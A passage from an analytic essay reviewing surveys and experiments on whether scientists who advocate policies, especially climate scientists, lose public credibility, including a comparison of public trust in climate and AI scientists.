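Lord Turnbull, a former head of the civil service, wrote in his foreword to Montford's report that scientists should not become "politicians or NGO activists". But the faults Montford lists are withholding data, deleting emails and putting pressure on journals, all of which a scientist who never campaigns can commit. Strong attachment to a cause can still motivate secrecy. Jones said in 2004 that he was withholding data from McIntyre mostly because McIntyre would "distort and misuse" it. Hansen had given a similar reason for refusing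 to acknowledge a small error in writing after his 1988 testimony, though of the two men only Hansen went on to campaign.

Secrecy and advocacy also call for different remedies. Scientists can share or withhold their data and code whether or not they campaign. If the damage came from secrecy, asking scientists to keep quiet about policy would not have prevented it. Russell's suggestions included more openness, but he also wanted "a concerted and sustained campaign to win hearts and minds", according to Orlowski (2010), in *Climategate report*. That suggestion would seem odd to people who believe that campaigning damages scientists' credibility.

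The dispute centred on a small number of emails, particularly ones that Jones had written or received, but over half of the survey respondents who followed the story said they had less trust in climate scientists generally. In this case, suspicion of misconduct spilled over to the wider field, mainly among people who were already inclined to be suspicious.

Open advocacy could reduce trust in climate scientists more than the leaked emails did, even though the emails led to accusations of fraud. Trust held up nationally in part because most Americans had never heard of the emails or soon forgot them, so it is weak evidence of how people react when they are paying attention. A prominent scientist who campaigns for years may also reach far more people than the emails did. To isolate the effect of advocacy, researchers have to show one group a scientist who has done nothing wrong and recommends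 a policy, show another group the same scientist recommending nothing, and compare how much each group trusts the scientist.

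## What the public and scientists say in surveys

Most people tell pollsters they want scientists to take part in public debate, and most climate scientists agree. The size of the public majority depends heavily on the wording of the question and, in the United States, on which party people support. Other surveys measure how much people trust particular kinds of scientist, and one uses the same scale for climate scientists and AI scientists.

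### What people say they want

*Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the German public, the American public and scientists who study climate change. Majorities of all three groups supported policy advocacy by climate researchers and expected them to engage more in politics. This is evidence against the view that the public considers such advocacy improper. It does not resolve Edwards's concern about trust, because people can approve of advocacy even if it makes them trust scientists less.

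The largest survey on the subject, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), asked 71,922 people about scientists in general. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in society and policymaking. Across all countries, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the public, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate for specific policies.

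The other 77% were not necessarily in favour, because the five-point scale had a middle option for people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Researchers who described their own study in Scientific American similarly found that people wanted to hear from scientists about relevant data but were less keen on advocacy for particular plans. The researchers concluded that the worry about endorsing specific policies "may not be entirely wrong."

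### How the wording changes the answer

In October 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 9,593 US adults for *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*. About half (51%) said scientists should take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues, and 48% said they should stay out. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted scientists to take an active role, while 64% of Republicans wanted them to stay out.

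Pew Research Center (2024) also published the exact questions, which make the split look less dramatic. Pew put that question to a random half of its sample. It asked the other half whether scientists have too much influence in policy debates, not enough, or about the right amount, and 20% said too much, 41% not enough, and 37% about right. Because Pew split the sample at random, the two halves should hold nearly the same opinions. The sampling error on each half, about two percentage points, is too small to explain the difference between 48% and 20%.

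The first question offered two choices, with no middle option. It also paired staying out of policy debates with "establishing sound scientific facts", which nearly everyone wants scientists to do, so some people may have chosen that answer mainly for the part about facts. The second question let people say that things were fine as they were. Republicans' answers also differed a lot between the two questions. While 64% wanted scientists to stay out of policy debates, only 34% thought scientists had too much influence.

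The two answers are compatible, because someone may want scientists to keep out of policy arguments and still think their findings get too little attention from officials. But both sides could quote the survey accurately, with campaigners for restraint citing the 48% and campaigners for advocacy citing the 20%. Neither question covers recommending a particular policy, which is what most of the dispute is about.

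Pew also found that only 43% of Americans thought scientific experts were usually better than other people at making good policy decisions about scientific issues, while 46% thought they were neither better nor worse. This doubt about experts' policy judgement resembles the objection that scientists abuse their authority when they recommend policies. Asked about bias, 50% said scientists judge by the facts alone, and 49% said scientists' judgements are as likely to be biased as anyone else's. That question concerns objectivity more than neutrality. Still, among about half of Americans, scientists do not have the reputation for impartiality that restraint is supposed to protect.

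### Trust by field and by party

The Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science surveyed 4,262 British adults between 8 and 11 May 2026. Research Agenda's *Data: Public trust in scientists* (2026) reports that 63% rated their trust in scientists in general at seven or more out of ten, and 5% at three or less. The share with high trust was 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists who work in government and 34% for those in private companies.

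The political divide in trust in climate scientists is much larger than that nine-point drop. According to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026), 84% of Green supporters had high trust in climate scientists, compared with 19% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) notes that this 65-point gap is the widest political divide over any field in the survey.

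The King's researchers concluded that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are experts than on whether they feel scientists are on the side of people like them. Among Greens, 71% felt this, compared with 60% of Labour supporters, 50% of Conservatives and 32% of Reform supporters. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, found a similar pattern among 927 Americans. They sorted people into five groups by how credible they considered scientists, from enthusiasts to the "estranged", and every group rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill.

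If people's doubts are mostly about scientists' motives, advocacy could raise or lower trust. A scientist who campaigns for a flood barrier may seem to be on the side of the people whose houses flood, but a taxpayer on higher ground may take the campaign as evidence that scientists serve someone else.

Some people think scientists are too political. In the King's survey, one in ten people with high trust agreed that scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, as did about a quarter of those with middling trust and 40% of those with low trust. *Institutional trust Science*, by More in Common, a research group that studies political division, reports that around three in ten Britons worry about political influence on science.

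Respondents to the King's survey could choose up to four actions that would make them more trusting. The most popular were correcting misinformation (45%) and explaining how research improves ordinary people's lives (44%). Explaining uncertainties came next at 31%, which supports Schneider's advice to publish the caveats somewhere. Fewer people (19%) chose advising policymakers on research findings. Recommending a policy was not among the actions reported, so the results don't show how many people would have chosen it.

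Political divisions over trust in scientists vary by country. Public & Science Sweden's *Evidence-informed policy important to Swedish voters* (2026) found high confidence in natural scientists among voters of both political blocs. Swedes were less confident in what researchers say about integration, crime, gender identity and teaching methods. A study of 26 countries, described by Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, found that right-leaning people trusted climate scientists less than left-leaning people, especially in wealthier democracies and English-speaking countries. Overall trust in climate scientists ranged from 58% in North America to 84% in South Asia.

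In some places, the public trusts climate scientists more than other scientists. An article on Changemakr lists China, Taiwan, South Korea, Egypt, Israel and Germany. It suggests that in China and Germany this may be partly because climate scientists play a visible role in shaping policy. That is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the opposite guess about Britain, that climate scientists have lost trust by being so visible.

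### Who is more believable with bad news

A survey reported in November 2026 seems to contradict all these findings of high trust. According to Times Higher Education's *Funders' focus on impact 'making scientists seem less credible'* (2026), people in Britain and Sweden often found scientists' statements less credible than businesspeople's views. But in Pew's survey, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, compared with 40% for business leaders.

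The difference is mostly in what the researchers asked. *Are scientists perceived as credible experts?* (Brostrom, Lawson and Sanchez Barrioluengo, 2024), apparently an earlier version of the same study, compared how credible people found statements about future technology and its consequences when they came from scientists, government, businesspeople or issue advocates. Scientists did relatively well when they predicted benefits, but businesspeople and special interest groups were more believable when the news was bad.

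This result is relevant to climate scientists and AI researchers who warn the public, because both deliver bad news. People may take a business's warnings about new technology more seriously because they expect it to praise the technology, though that explanation is not in the abstract of the 2024 paper. The result is also limited to forecasts about technology, and the scientists in these statements were not calling for a policy.

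### What scientists think and do

Dablander and colleagues surveyed 9,220 scientists in many countries and fields for a study published in 2024. Of these, 29% had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined a legal protest and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience, according to *Actions speak louder than words*, an essay in favour of scientific activism. Climate researchers reported about twice as many kinds of civic action as other scientists. *Out of the labs and into the streets* adds that more respondents agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest, and almost half said they were willing to engage in civil disobedience.

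These percentages probably overstate how active scientists are, because people who care about the climate have more reason to complete a survey about it. This bias can also distort the comparison between climate researchers and other scientists, but to a lesser degree.

An earlier survey of scientists involved with the IPCC produced much higher numbers. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* cites it as finding that 81% thought scientists should engage in advocacy on climate change and 66% did so themselves. As with the surveys of the public, the difference need not mean that opinions changed. IPCC authors are more involved in policy than most scientists, and they may also have had a broader idea of advocacy, like the interviewee who counted any statement containing a "should".

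In that survey, more scientists approved of advocacy than practised it. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, a study of scientists in disputes over COVID-19 policy, describes earlier research with a similar pattern, in which climate scientists keep their distance from politics but expect their peers to advocate. Fear of colleagues' reactions would explain the gap. A scientist who campaigns for stronger climate policy bears the professional risk, while every scientist who wants that policy benefits.

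Kim (2026), in *From barriers to boundaries*, reanalysed the answers of the 9,220 scientists to separate two opinions that people often treat as one. The first is about whether only scientists whose work concerns the climate should act, or scientists more broadly. The second is about what they may do, particularly whether protest is legitimate as well as advocacy. Combining the two gives four types of scientist.

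Scientists' acceptance of protest was mainly associated with their political position and closeness to activist networks. Whether they thought other scientists should act too was mainly associated with how closely their research related to the climate. A left-leaning chemist and a moderate climatologist could therefore agree that scientists should speak out but disagree about who should do it and how. Scientists' views on what was appropriate only partly matched their reported behaviour. Someone may approve of protest but have no time for it, or may have marched once without thinking that scientists in general should.

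Kolhep, Schmid-Petri and Schlögl surveyed 249 climate scientists at German institutions for *Navigating the science-policy interface* (2026). They identified five profiles: Advocating Brokers, Engaged Advocates, Reserved Academics, Policy Advisors and Traditional Academics. Only a small minority were Traditional Academics, who prefer to stay detached from society and policy. This fits Pielke's doubt that many pure scientists exist. The Advocating Brokers fit his scheme less well, because he treats brokers and advocates as having opposite effects on a decision-maker's choices, while some of the surveyed scientists apparently see themselves as both.

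The result shows that few German climate scientists want to be isolated from politics altogether. The rest do not necessarily campaign, since a scientist can advise a ministry for years and never recommend a policy in public.

### Climate and AI scientists on one scale

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares American adults' views of climate science, AI science and science in general, using the same 13 items for each. The samples came from a national panel. In November 2023, 1,538 people rated climate science. Another 1,555 people in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 rated both AI science and science in general. The items cover credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, benefit to society and willingness to correct mistakes. Scores in the table run from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable), except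 in the last row, which gives the gap between liberals and conservatives on all 13 items combined.

| | Climate scientists (2023) | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Benefit me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |
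| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| *Gap between liberals and conservatives* | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Americans rated AI scientists only 0.18 points lower than climate scientists on competence, but 0.65 points lower on trustworthiness. Answers on a five-point item typically have a standard deviation of a little over one point. Dividing the trustworthiness gap by an assumed standard deviation of 1.2 gives an effect size (*d*) of about 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. The different survey dates are unlikely to explain the gap, because ratings of science in general hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

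AI scientists got their lowest score on "unintended consequences", which measures whether people think work in a field is causing effects nobody intended. A low score means more people think so, because Walter and colleagues score the item in reverse. They identify this belief as the main reason for AI's poor overall rating.

But this item does not measure whether people believe what AI scientists tell them. Someone who believes leading AI researchers when they say their technology is dangerous should agree that AI research may have unintended consequences, and that answer lowers AI scientists' score. Climate scientists don't have this problem to the same degree, because they mostly warn about emissions from other people's power stations and cars, while AI researchers often warn about something they or their colleagues are building. The low trustworthiness score is harder to explain this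 way, although a person might reasonably hesitate to trust someone who builds something they call dangerous.

Employers may also explain part of the difference. In a British poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*, 87% trusted scientists, researchers and engineers at universities to follow rules and regulations, but only 48% trusted scientists in private companies to do so. Many prominent AI researchers work for companies, while most climate scientists work for universities or public laboratories, so Americans may have been rating the companies as much as the science.

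Political ideology, by contrast, accounted for 31% of the variation in people's overall ratings of climate science, 17% for science in general in 2025, and 2% for AI science. Liberals rated all three more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap for AI was small and had narrowed from 0.48 points in 2024. People who watched more Fox News, a conservative channel, gave climate science lower ratings, but watching it made no measurable difference to ratings of AI science in 2025. Ideology also predicted support for federal funding of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI research.

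Climate scientists' overall rating did not differ significantly from that of scientists in general, but liberals and conservatives were much further apart on climate science than on science in general. Decades of public argument over the climate may have raised climate scientists' standing with one side and lowered it with the other, which the average would hide.

"AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. When the last interviews took place in February 2025, AI researchers who recommended policies faced a warier audience than climate scientists did, but one that had not yet divided by party. The partisan gap had shrunk in one year, but it could grow again as parties take positions on regulating AI.

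### Why the surveys cannot show what advocacy does

These surveys don't show whether advocacy changes trust. People who say what scientists should do are stating a general rule, which they may not apply to a real case. A voter who wants scientists to stay out of policy may still welcome one who argues against a carbon tax, if the voter also opposes the tax. Bhatti and Wald cite earlier research in which people viewed scientists more favourably if they already supported the policies the scientists recommended. Statements can also differ from conduct, as in the survey of 9,220 scientists, where almost half were willing to engage in civil disobedience and 10% had done so.

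Comparing fields does not help much either, because they differ in many ways besides advocacy. Climate science has expensive implications for the oil and coal industries, and American parties have taken opposite sides on it. Critics attacked Santer and Mann although neither is known to have recommended a policy beforehand. Conservatives might still trust the field less than liberals do even if no climate scientist had ever recommended a policy.

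Changes over time also can't show whether advocacy reduces trust. The share of Americans who wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates fell from 60% in spring 2020 to 48% in September 2022. Over roughly the same period, confidence in scientists fell from 87% to 77%. Scientists were unusually prominent in policy during the pandemic, and their advocacy may have contributed to the decline, but so may school closures, changing health advice and the many deaths. Among Republicans, confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in 2024, while among Democrats it was about the same as before the pandemic. A January 2026 update from the Pew Research Center found both parties' views largely unchanged from a year earlier.

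The direction of causation is also uncertain. In the King's survey, people with low trust were four times as likely as people with high trust to say that scientists care more about causes than about scientific progress. They may have lost trust because scientists seemed political, or they may have already distrusted scientists and agreed with a criticism that fit their distrust, as many conservatives probably did when pollsters asked about the 2009 emails.

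Pew's results give a rough idea of how many people could react the way Edwards feared. In 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and 48% wanted them to stay out of policy debates. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of Americans must have held both views. Among Republicans, the figures were 66% and 64%, so at least 30% must have held both.

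## Experiments on scientists who recommend policies

Researchers use vignette experiments to test how recommending a policy affects a scientist's credibility. They randomly assign each person one of several versions of the same message, then ask everyone the same questions. In most of these experiments, the recommendation reduced the scientist's credibility little or not at all. There are exceptions, and the largest loss was in the one study that used footage of real scientists.

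### Six Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted a recent interview. Only the post varied. In the mildest version, Wilson reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, as Pielke's honest broker would, or urged action without saying what kind. Two versions called for a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants or more nuclear plants.

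Readers rated both Wilson and the scientific community, so the experiment, published in 2017, also tested whether his advocacy affected the credibility of scientists in general. A member of the team wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that neither rating noticeably declined for most kinds of advocacy. Wilson's credibility dropped only when he called for nuclear plants, and then only slightly, according to Eos. Kotcher, who had surveyed 1,235 people, concluded in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

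The publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), counted six advocacy statements, five of which did no harm. This overstates the evidence, because only three of the six posts recommended anything. Two of those three did no measurable harm. Two of the three named a policy, and one of these lowered Wilson's credibility.

The researchers suspected that readers had reacted to the policy rather than to the advocacy. This is plausible, since nuclear plants were unpopular, as dana1981 (2017) points out in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*. But coal limits and nuclear plants differ in many other ways, and comparing two policies cannot show which difference mattered.

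Conservatives rated Wilson lower than other readers did whichever post they saw, so part of their distrust was unrelated to his advice. Readers also judged all six posts to be more scientific than political, so the experiment tested only fairly mild advocacy. Wilson was also an older white man who looked the way many people expect a scientist to look.

### Hand-washing signs and compulsory flu shots

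Some of the same researchers then varied how contested the policy was. For *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper opinion article by the same Dr Wilson in October and November 2015. The article was about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the dangers. A second added a law that most people would accept, and a third added a law likely to divide them.

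For flu, the acceptable law would put up hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the contested one would require every American to get a yearly flu shot. For severe weather, the acceptable law would provide weather alerts, and the contested one would restrict building near the coast. For climate, the acceptable law would offer tax rebates for solar panels.

The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the version that described only the dangers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

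| Topic | Acceptable law | Contested law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42, so the loss over compulsory flu shots comes to

0.38 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.27,

which is a small effect by the usual convention. The gain from recommending solar rebates is about 0.2.

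The loss on flu is more certain than the three gains. If the recommendations had no effect, eight comparisons with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34, treating the comparisons as independent). But chance would produce a loss as large as the one on flu less than once in 1,000 tries.

Controversy alone does not explain why Wilson lost credibility for recommending the flu mandate but not the contested climate law, since participants rated the two similarly controversial (3.64 and 3.51 out of 5). Beall and colleagues suggest the reason is that a compulsory vaccine affects everyone's body, while few people own land by the sea. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because they proposed it after seeing the results and the policies differed between topics. If they are right, scientists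 should worry less about how controversial a policy is than about what it would require of their audience.

The study has some technical weaknesses. A programming error gave the credibility scale eight buttons but only seven labels. The error probably had little effect on the results, because every group used the same scale. The participants had also signed up for an online survey panel, and people who do so may view science more favorably than other Americans.

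### Facts that already sound political

Readers may not see a neutral statement about the climate as neutral. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, analysed responses from 808 people who had read Wilson's warnings without any policy recommendation. They were apparently the comparison groups from the same experiment. They saw Wilson as more conservative when he warned about marijuana and more liberal when he warned about climate change, although most placed him near the middle.

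His credibility also varied by topic, and was 0.33 points lower when he wrote about climate change than about flu. But the researchers had introduced him as a public health expert for flu and as a meteorologist for climate change, so some readers may just have preferred the health expert. Comparing topics within one profession avoids this problem. As a health expert, he scored 0.56 points lower when he wrote about marijuana than about flu, a larger drop than the one over compulsory flu shots. As a meteorologist, he scored only 0.08 points lower when he wrote about climate change than about severe weather, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

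Raising a divisive subject can therefore sometimes reduce trust in a scientist more than recommending a policy does, though the evidence that this happens with climate change is weak. The other experiments compare advice with a factual statement on the same subject, so they measure only the additional effect of the advice. A reader who already distrusts anyone who talks about global warming has less trust to lose when the scientist recommends a tax.

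### Dutch garden tiles

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest gain from advocacy. The researchers surveyed 996 Dutch adults in January 2025. They adapted an article from KlimaatHelpdesk, a website where experts answer the public's questions about the climate, and attributed it to an invented professor, Ben van Weel. The neutral version explained that gardens with plants keep cities cooler than gardens covered in tiles. The advocating version added "get rid of those garden tiles!" and van Weel's opinion that the government should encourage greener gardens.

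The researchers had predicted that both versions would be equally credible. Readers rated the author on nine traits, using a scale from 1 to 7, and the advocate scored slightly higher. Half the readers of each version also saw a bar chart and the other half saw a photograph. No two of the resulting four groups differed significantly, but the advocate's higher score was significant when the researchers ignored the pictures and compared the two texts (*p* = 0.005). This comparison was fair because their main question was about the text and the choice of picture made no difference. With about 500 readers per text, that *p*-value corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.18.

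The advice may not have caused the gain. The advocating text was also more personal, with van Weel mentioning that he had removed the tiles from his own garden. Ratings of his sensitivity rose most, while ratings of his expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not change significantly. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier work by Attari and others in which a scientist lost much credibility when readers learned that his carbon footprint was high. Readers may have liked van Weel for following his own advice. A third version with the advice but without the garden story would have shown whether the advice alone caused the gain.

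The advocacy also had a small polarising effect that the average does not show. Readers who were worried about climate change found the advocate more credible than the neutral author, and those who were not worried found him less credible. Most of the sample was fairly worried, so the same text could lower a scientist's credibility with a more sceptical audience, even on a subject as uncontroversial as garden tiles.

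### Krosnick's footage of real scientists

Jon Krosnick, whose surveys found little lasting damage from the 2009 emails, also ran the experiment that best supports Edwards. Viewers watched footage of real climate scientists speaking in public. Some saw only a discussion of the science, and others also saw a call to action. *On Advocacy and Trust in Science* (Neeley, 2013), published two weeks after Edwards's article, described the study, quoting a report by the journalist Paul Voosen from the previous summer. The figures are for 548 viewers with a household income under $50,000 or no more than a high school diploma.

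| Share of the 548 viewers | Science only | Science and call to action |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the scientist | 48% | 32% |
| Thought the scientist accurate | 47% | 36% |
| Trusted all scientists | 60% | 52% |
| Wanted government to "do a lot" | 62% | 49% |
| Believed humans cause climate change | 81% | 67% |

If half of these viewers saw each version, the margin of error on each difference is about eight points, so the true fall in trust in the speaker would be between about 8 and 24 points. Trust in all scientists fell by eight points, which is about the same as the margin of error, so the evidence for the spillover Edwards feared is only borderline.

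These effects are large. If trust follows a bell curve, a drop from 48% to 32% corresponds to an effect size of about 0.4, which is 1.5 times the loss of trust over compulsory flu shots. This group isn't marginal either, since the median American household earned about $51,000 in 2012.

No known publication gives the result for the whole sample, and it could be very different from this group's. Suppose the group made up half of all viewers. Overall trust would have fallen by 8 points if the other half did not react, but would not have changed if the other half trusted the advocate 16 points more. The figures also do not show that poorer or less educated viewers reacted differently from the rest. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the changes in the two groups directly.

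If researchers test ten subgroups and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. A group defined by low income *or* little education looks like it could have come from such a search. But assuming equal halves, chance alone would produce a 16-point drop only about once in 10,000 tries, so a search through ten groups would not explain it. The search could still have exaggerated the effect, because the group that stands out is often one in which luck has added to a real effect.

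The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that some audiences react badly to a live call to action, but it is poor evidence of how badly the public as a whole reacts. In August 2013 it was still unpublished, and Krosnick's group was collecting more data. Neeley thought it would be a serious misreading to conclude that scientists should never advocate.

### Whether the reader already wants the policy

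Two Swiss experiments tested a distinction much like Tim Palmer's, between explaining what a goal requires and saying which goal to pursue. In the first experiment in *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects* (2022), 367 people read a tweet by a fictional Professor Keller. One version presented a higher carbon tax as an effective way to limit climate change. In the other, Keller called the internationally agreed climate goals inadequate and urged the government to raise the tax accordingly.

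Readers rated the professor who rejected the official goals 4.22 out of 6 for trustworthiness and the one who did not 4.35, a difference that was not significant (*d* = 0.13). They found the professor who rejected the goals slightly less objective. A second experiment, in which 819 people each saw both kinds of tweet, also found no difference in trustworthiness.

Readers' existing support for the policy strongly predicted their trust. In the second experiment, this held for both renewable energy subsidies and carbon taxes. The nuclear and flu results fit this pattern if many readers opposed those policies. Beall and colleagues found that readers' political ideology did not explain their findings, but ideology is only a rough guide to what someone thinks of a particular law. Plenty of liberals, for example, dislike compulsory vaccination.

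The experiments did not randomly assign support for a carbon tax, however. Some participants may have trusted Keller because they wanted the tax, and others may have wanted the tax because they trusted climate scientists. Both versions also presented carbon taxes favourably, so the experiments compared two ways of favouring a policy, and no group read only about the science.

The researchers also excluded anyone whose ratings were at least two standard deviations from the average, which removed 64 of the 883 people in the second experiment. This is a common way to filter out careless answers, but it is awkward here because it could also remove the people Edwards had in mind, who are outraged by a scientist's politics and give him the lowest possible score.

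### Expected motives, stated values and feelings

Trust also depends on what people think scientists are trying to do. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012) led some participants to believe that most climate scientists want to inform the public, and others to believe that they want to persuade it. Participants then read either an informative or a persuasive message. According to Beall and colleagues, each message raised trust when it matched what readers expected and lowered trust when it did not.

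Van Sebille and colleagues take this to mean that trust does not fall when scientists are open about their motives. The experiment supports that only indirectly, because it changed readers' beliefs about climate scientists in general, and no scientist in it disclosed any motives. A scientist who tells readers she wants to persuade them may set the right expectation or may just make them wary.

Elliott and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of disclosing values. A public health scientist stated a commitment either to economic growth or to public health, or stated no values, and then reached a conclusion that either fitted those values or went against them. According to *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects*, trust seemed to depend on whether the reader shared the scientist's values. Schmidt's advice to state values openly may be right as a matter of honesty, but scientists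 who follow it will lose trust among people who hold other values.

Beall and colleagues also asked readers why Dr Wilson had written his article. Readers who thought he wanted to serve the public rated him more credible on all four topics, and those who thought he wanted to promote himself rated him less credible. Readers who thought he wanted to persuade people did not rate him less credible on any topic, and they rated him more credible on flu and climate change. The call for compulsory flu shots made readers less likely to think that he wanted to serve the public, which may be why it lowered his credibility. But readers chose these motives themselves. Someone who disliked Wilson would probably have accused him of self-promotion and also rated him less honest, without either judgement causing the other.

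Showing emotion seems fairly safe for a scientist's credibility. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) gave 882 Americans a blog post by a Professor Wilson, who was hopeful about the planet's future, frightened, or neutral. He either told a story about his family in a heat wave or gave statistics about heat waves. Readers rated his credibility at 5.02 out of 7 when he was hopeful, 5.01 when he was frightened and 4.86 when he was neutral, and these scores did not differ significantly. His credibility score was the same whether he told the story or gave the statistics.

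The combination did matter in one case. When he told the family story without expressing any feeling, his credibility was 4.70, compared with 5.18 when he told it hopefully. Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that a scientist's tone should match the kind of message. This advice is sensible but goes somewhat beyond the data, since his tone made no significant difference to his credibility in the statistical version.

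### Whether the advice changes anyone's mind

Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist then at the University of Bristol, told Eos that whether a credible scientist's statement changes attitudes is "a different question" from whether it harms the scientist.

Van Sebille and colleagues asked readers with gardens whether they now felt called to make them greener. Overall, the advocating text did no better than the neutral one. People with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to do, seemed a little more moved by the neutral text, though this could be chance because few of them were in the survey. The only significant difference was among people whose gardens were already mostly green, who responded more to the advocating text. Similarly, readers found the frightened Professor Wilson's blog post more emotionally intense than the others but were no more willing to act.

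In an article for The Conversation, Toby Bolsen and Risa Palm describe an experiment on who is best placed to deliver a message about climate change. Americans read that climate change threatened either national security or the environment, along with a call to promote energy efficiency and renewable energy. The researchers attributed the text to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders or Democratic leaders, or left it unattributed.

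Climate scientists were the least effective source. When they gave the warning about the environment, it worked no better than the same text with no source. When they gave the warning about national security, people became less likely to believe that the climate was changing and less supportive of laws to limit emissions. Military leaders influenced Republicans most, particularly on national security.

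Bolsen and Palm comment that scientists who engage in political advocacy can weaken the effect of their expertise. Their experiment did not test this, because every version contained the same recommendation and only the name attached to it changed. It does suggest that expertise has limits, perhaps because readers doubted that a climate scientist knows much about the military. That doubt would resemble the objection that scientists abuse their authority when they speak outside their field. Whatever the reason, scientists who want to persuade Republicans might have more effect if they briefed a general than if they wrote to a newspaper.

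Krosnick's viewers who saw the call to action were also less likely to want the government to do a lot. If that result is right, the call to action reduced support for what it recommended.

All these scientists spoke alone, but in real campaigns scientists often sign joint letters. A long list of names may seem less like one person's opinion, or more like a lobby. Researchers have begun to study joint advocacy and its effect on actual votes, as in *How scientists' collective climate advocacy affects public trust in scientists* (Giles, 2024).

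### What "no significant effect" leaves open

When researchers report no significant effect, they mean that any difference they found was small enough for chance to explain. A real loss may still be there. How large a loss an experiment can miss depends mainly on the number of people in each group. For two groups of *n* people, the margin of error on the effect size is about

1.96 × √(2/*n*).

If Kotcher's six groups were equal in size, each had about 206 people, which gives a margin of error of 0.19. An experiment that size can find no difference even when the true effect is a loss of nearly 0.2. If half of all readers would otherwise have called Wilson credible, a loss of 0.19 would reduce that share to about 43%. The result for the contested climate law in Beall and colleagues' experiment is similarly uncertain. The estimated change was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was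 about a quarter of a point either way, so the true loss could have been nearly as large as the gain from recommending solar rebates.

A researcher who wants to show that advocacy is harmless should decide beforehand what size of loss would be too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 takes at least 770 people in each group, and ruling out 0.05 takes about 3,100. One way to reach these numbers is a megastudy, in which many messages share a single comparison group. *Preregistration* (2026) describes a megastudy of 20 ways to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists.

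The experiments also differ from ordinary life in ways that could make the measured effects too small or too large. Readers knew only a few lines about Wilson or van Weel, so one recommendation may have influenced them more than it would coming from someone familiar. On the other hand, none of these experiments included a critic, while real advocates have opponents who call them biased, as Hansen's did for decades. Participants also read only one message, once. The effect of a hundred such messages over ten years might add up, or people might get used to scientists who give advice and stop minding.

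The topic also matters. Few people have strong political feelings about garden tiles, and the ratings in that study were already so high that they had little room to rise. The two largest American experiments took place in 2014 and 2015, before the pandemic, when Republicans had much more confidence in scientists than they do now. A call for compulsory vaccination would probably damage Dr Wilson's credibility more today.

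Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026), in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on the advocate, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting. They found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines credibility, and the effects that do appear tend to be modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. Their narrative review weighs studies by judgement and does not calculate an average effect. Several of its authors also ran experiments or interviews in this field, and two of them, Messling and van Eck, co-wrote the reply to Büntgen. Their conclusion is still cautious, and it supports neither the view that advocacy is harmless nor the view that it is ruinous.

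## Experiments on scientists who protest or take political sides

The scientists in those experiments only gave advice in articles, posts and interviews. Fewer researchers have tested what happens to scientists who block roads or back candidates, and the results are less reassuring.

### Scientist Rebellion and the signal of urgency

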